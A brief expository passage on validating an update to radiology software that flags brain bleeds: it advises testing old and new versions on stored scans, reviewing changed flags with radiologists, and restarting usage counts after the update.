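Before a department installs an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans, including bleeds that the old version missed. This takes far fewer scans than comparing the versions on new patients. The scans whose flags changed are worth reviewing, and radiologists should see examples, particularly any bleeds that only the old version flagged. After the update, the department has to restart its counts of how radiologists treat flagged and unflagged scans, because the new version will miss different bleeds and radiologists will need time to learn which.
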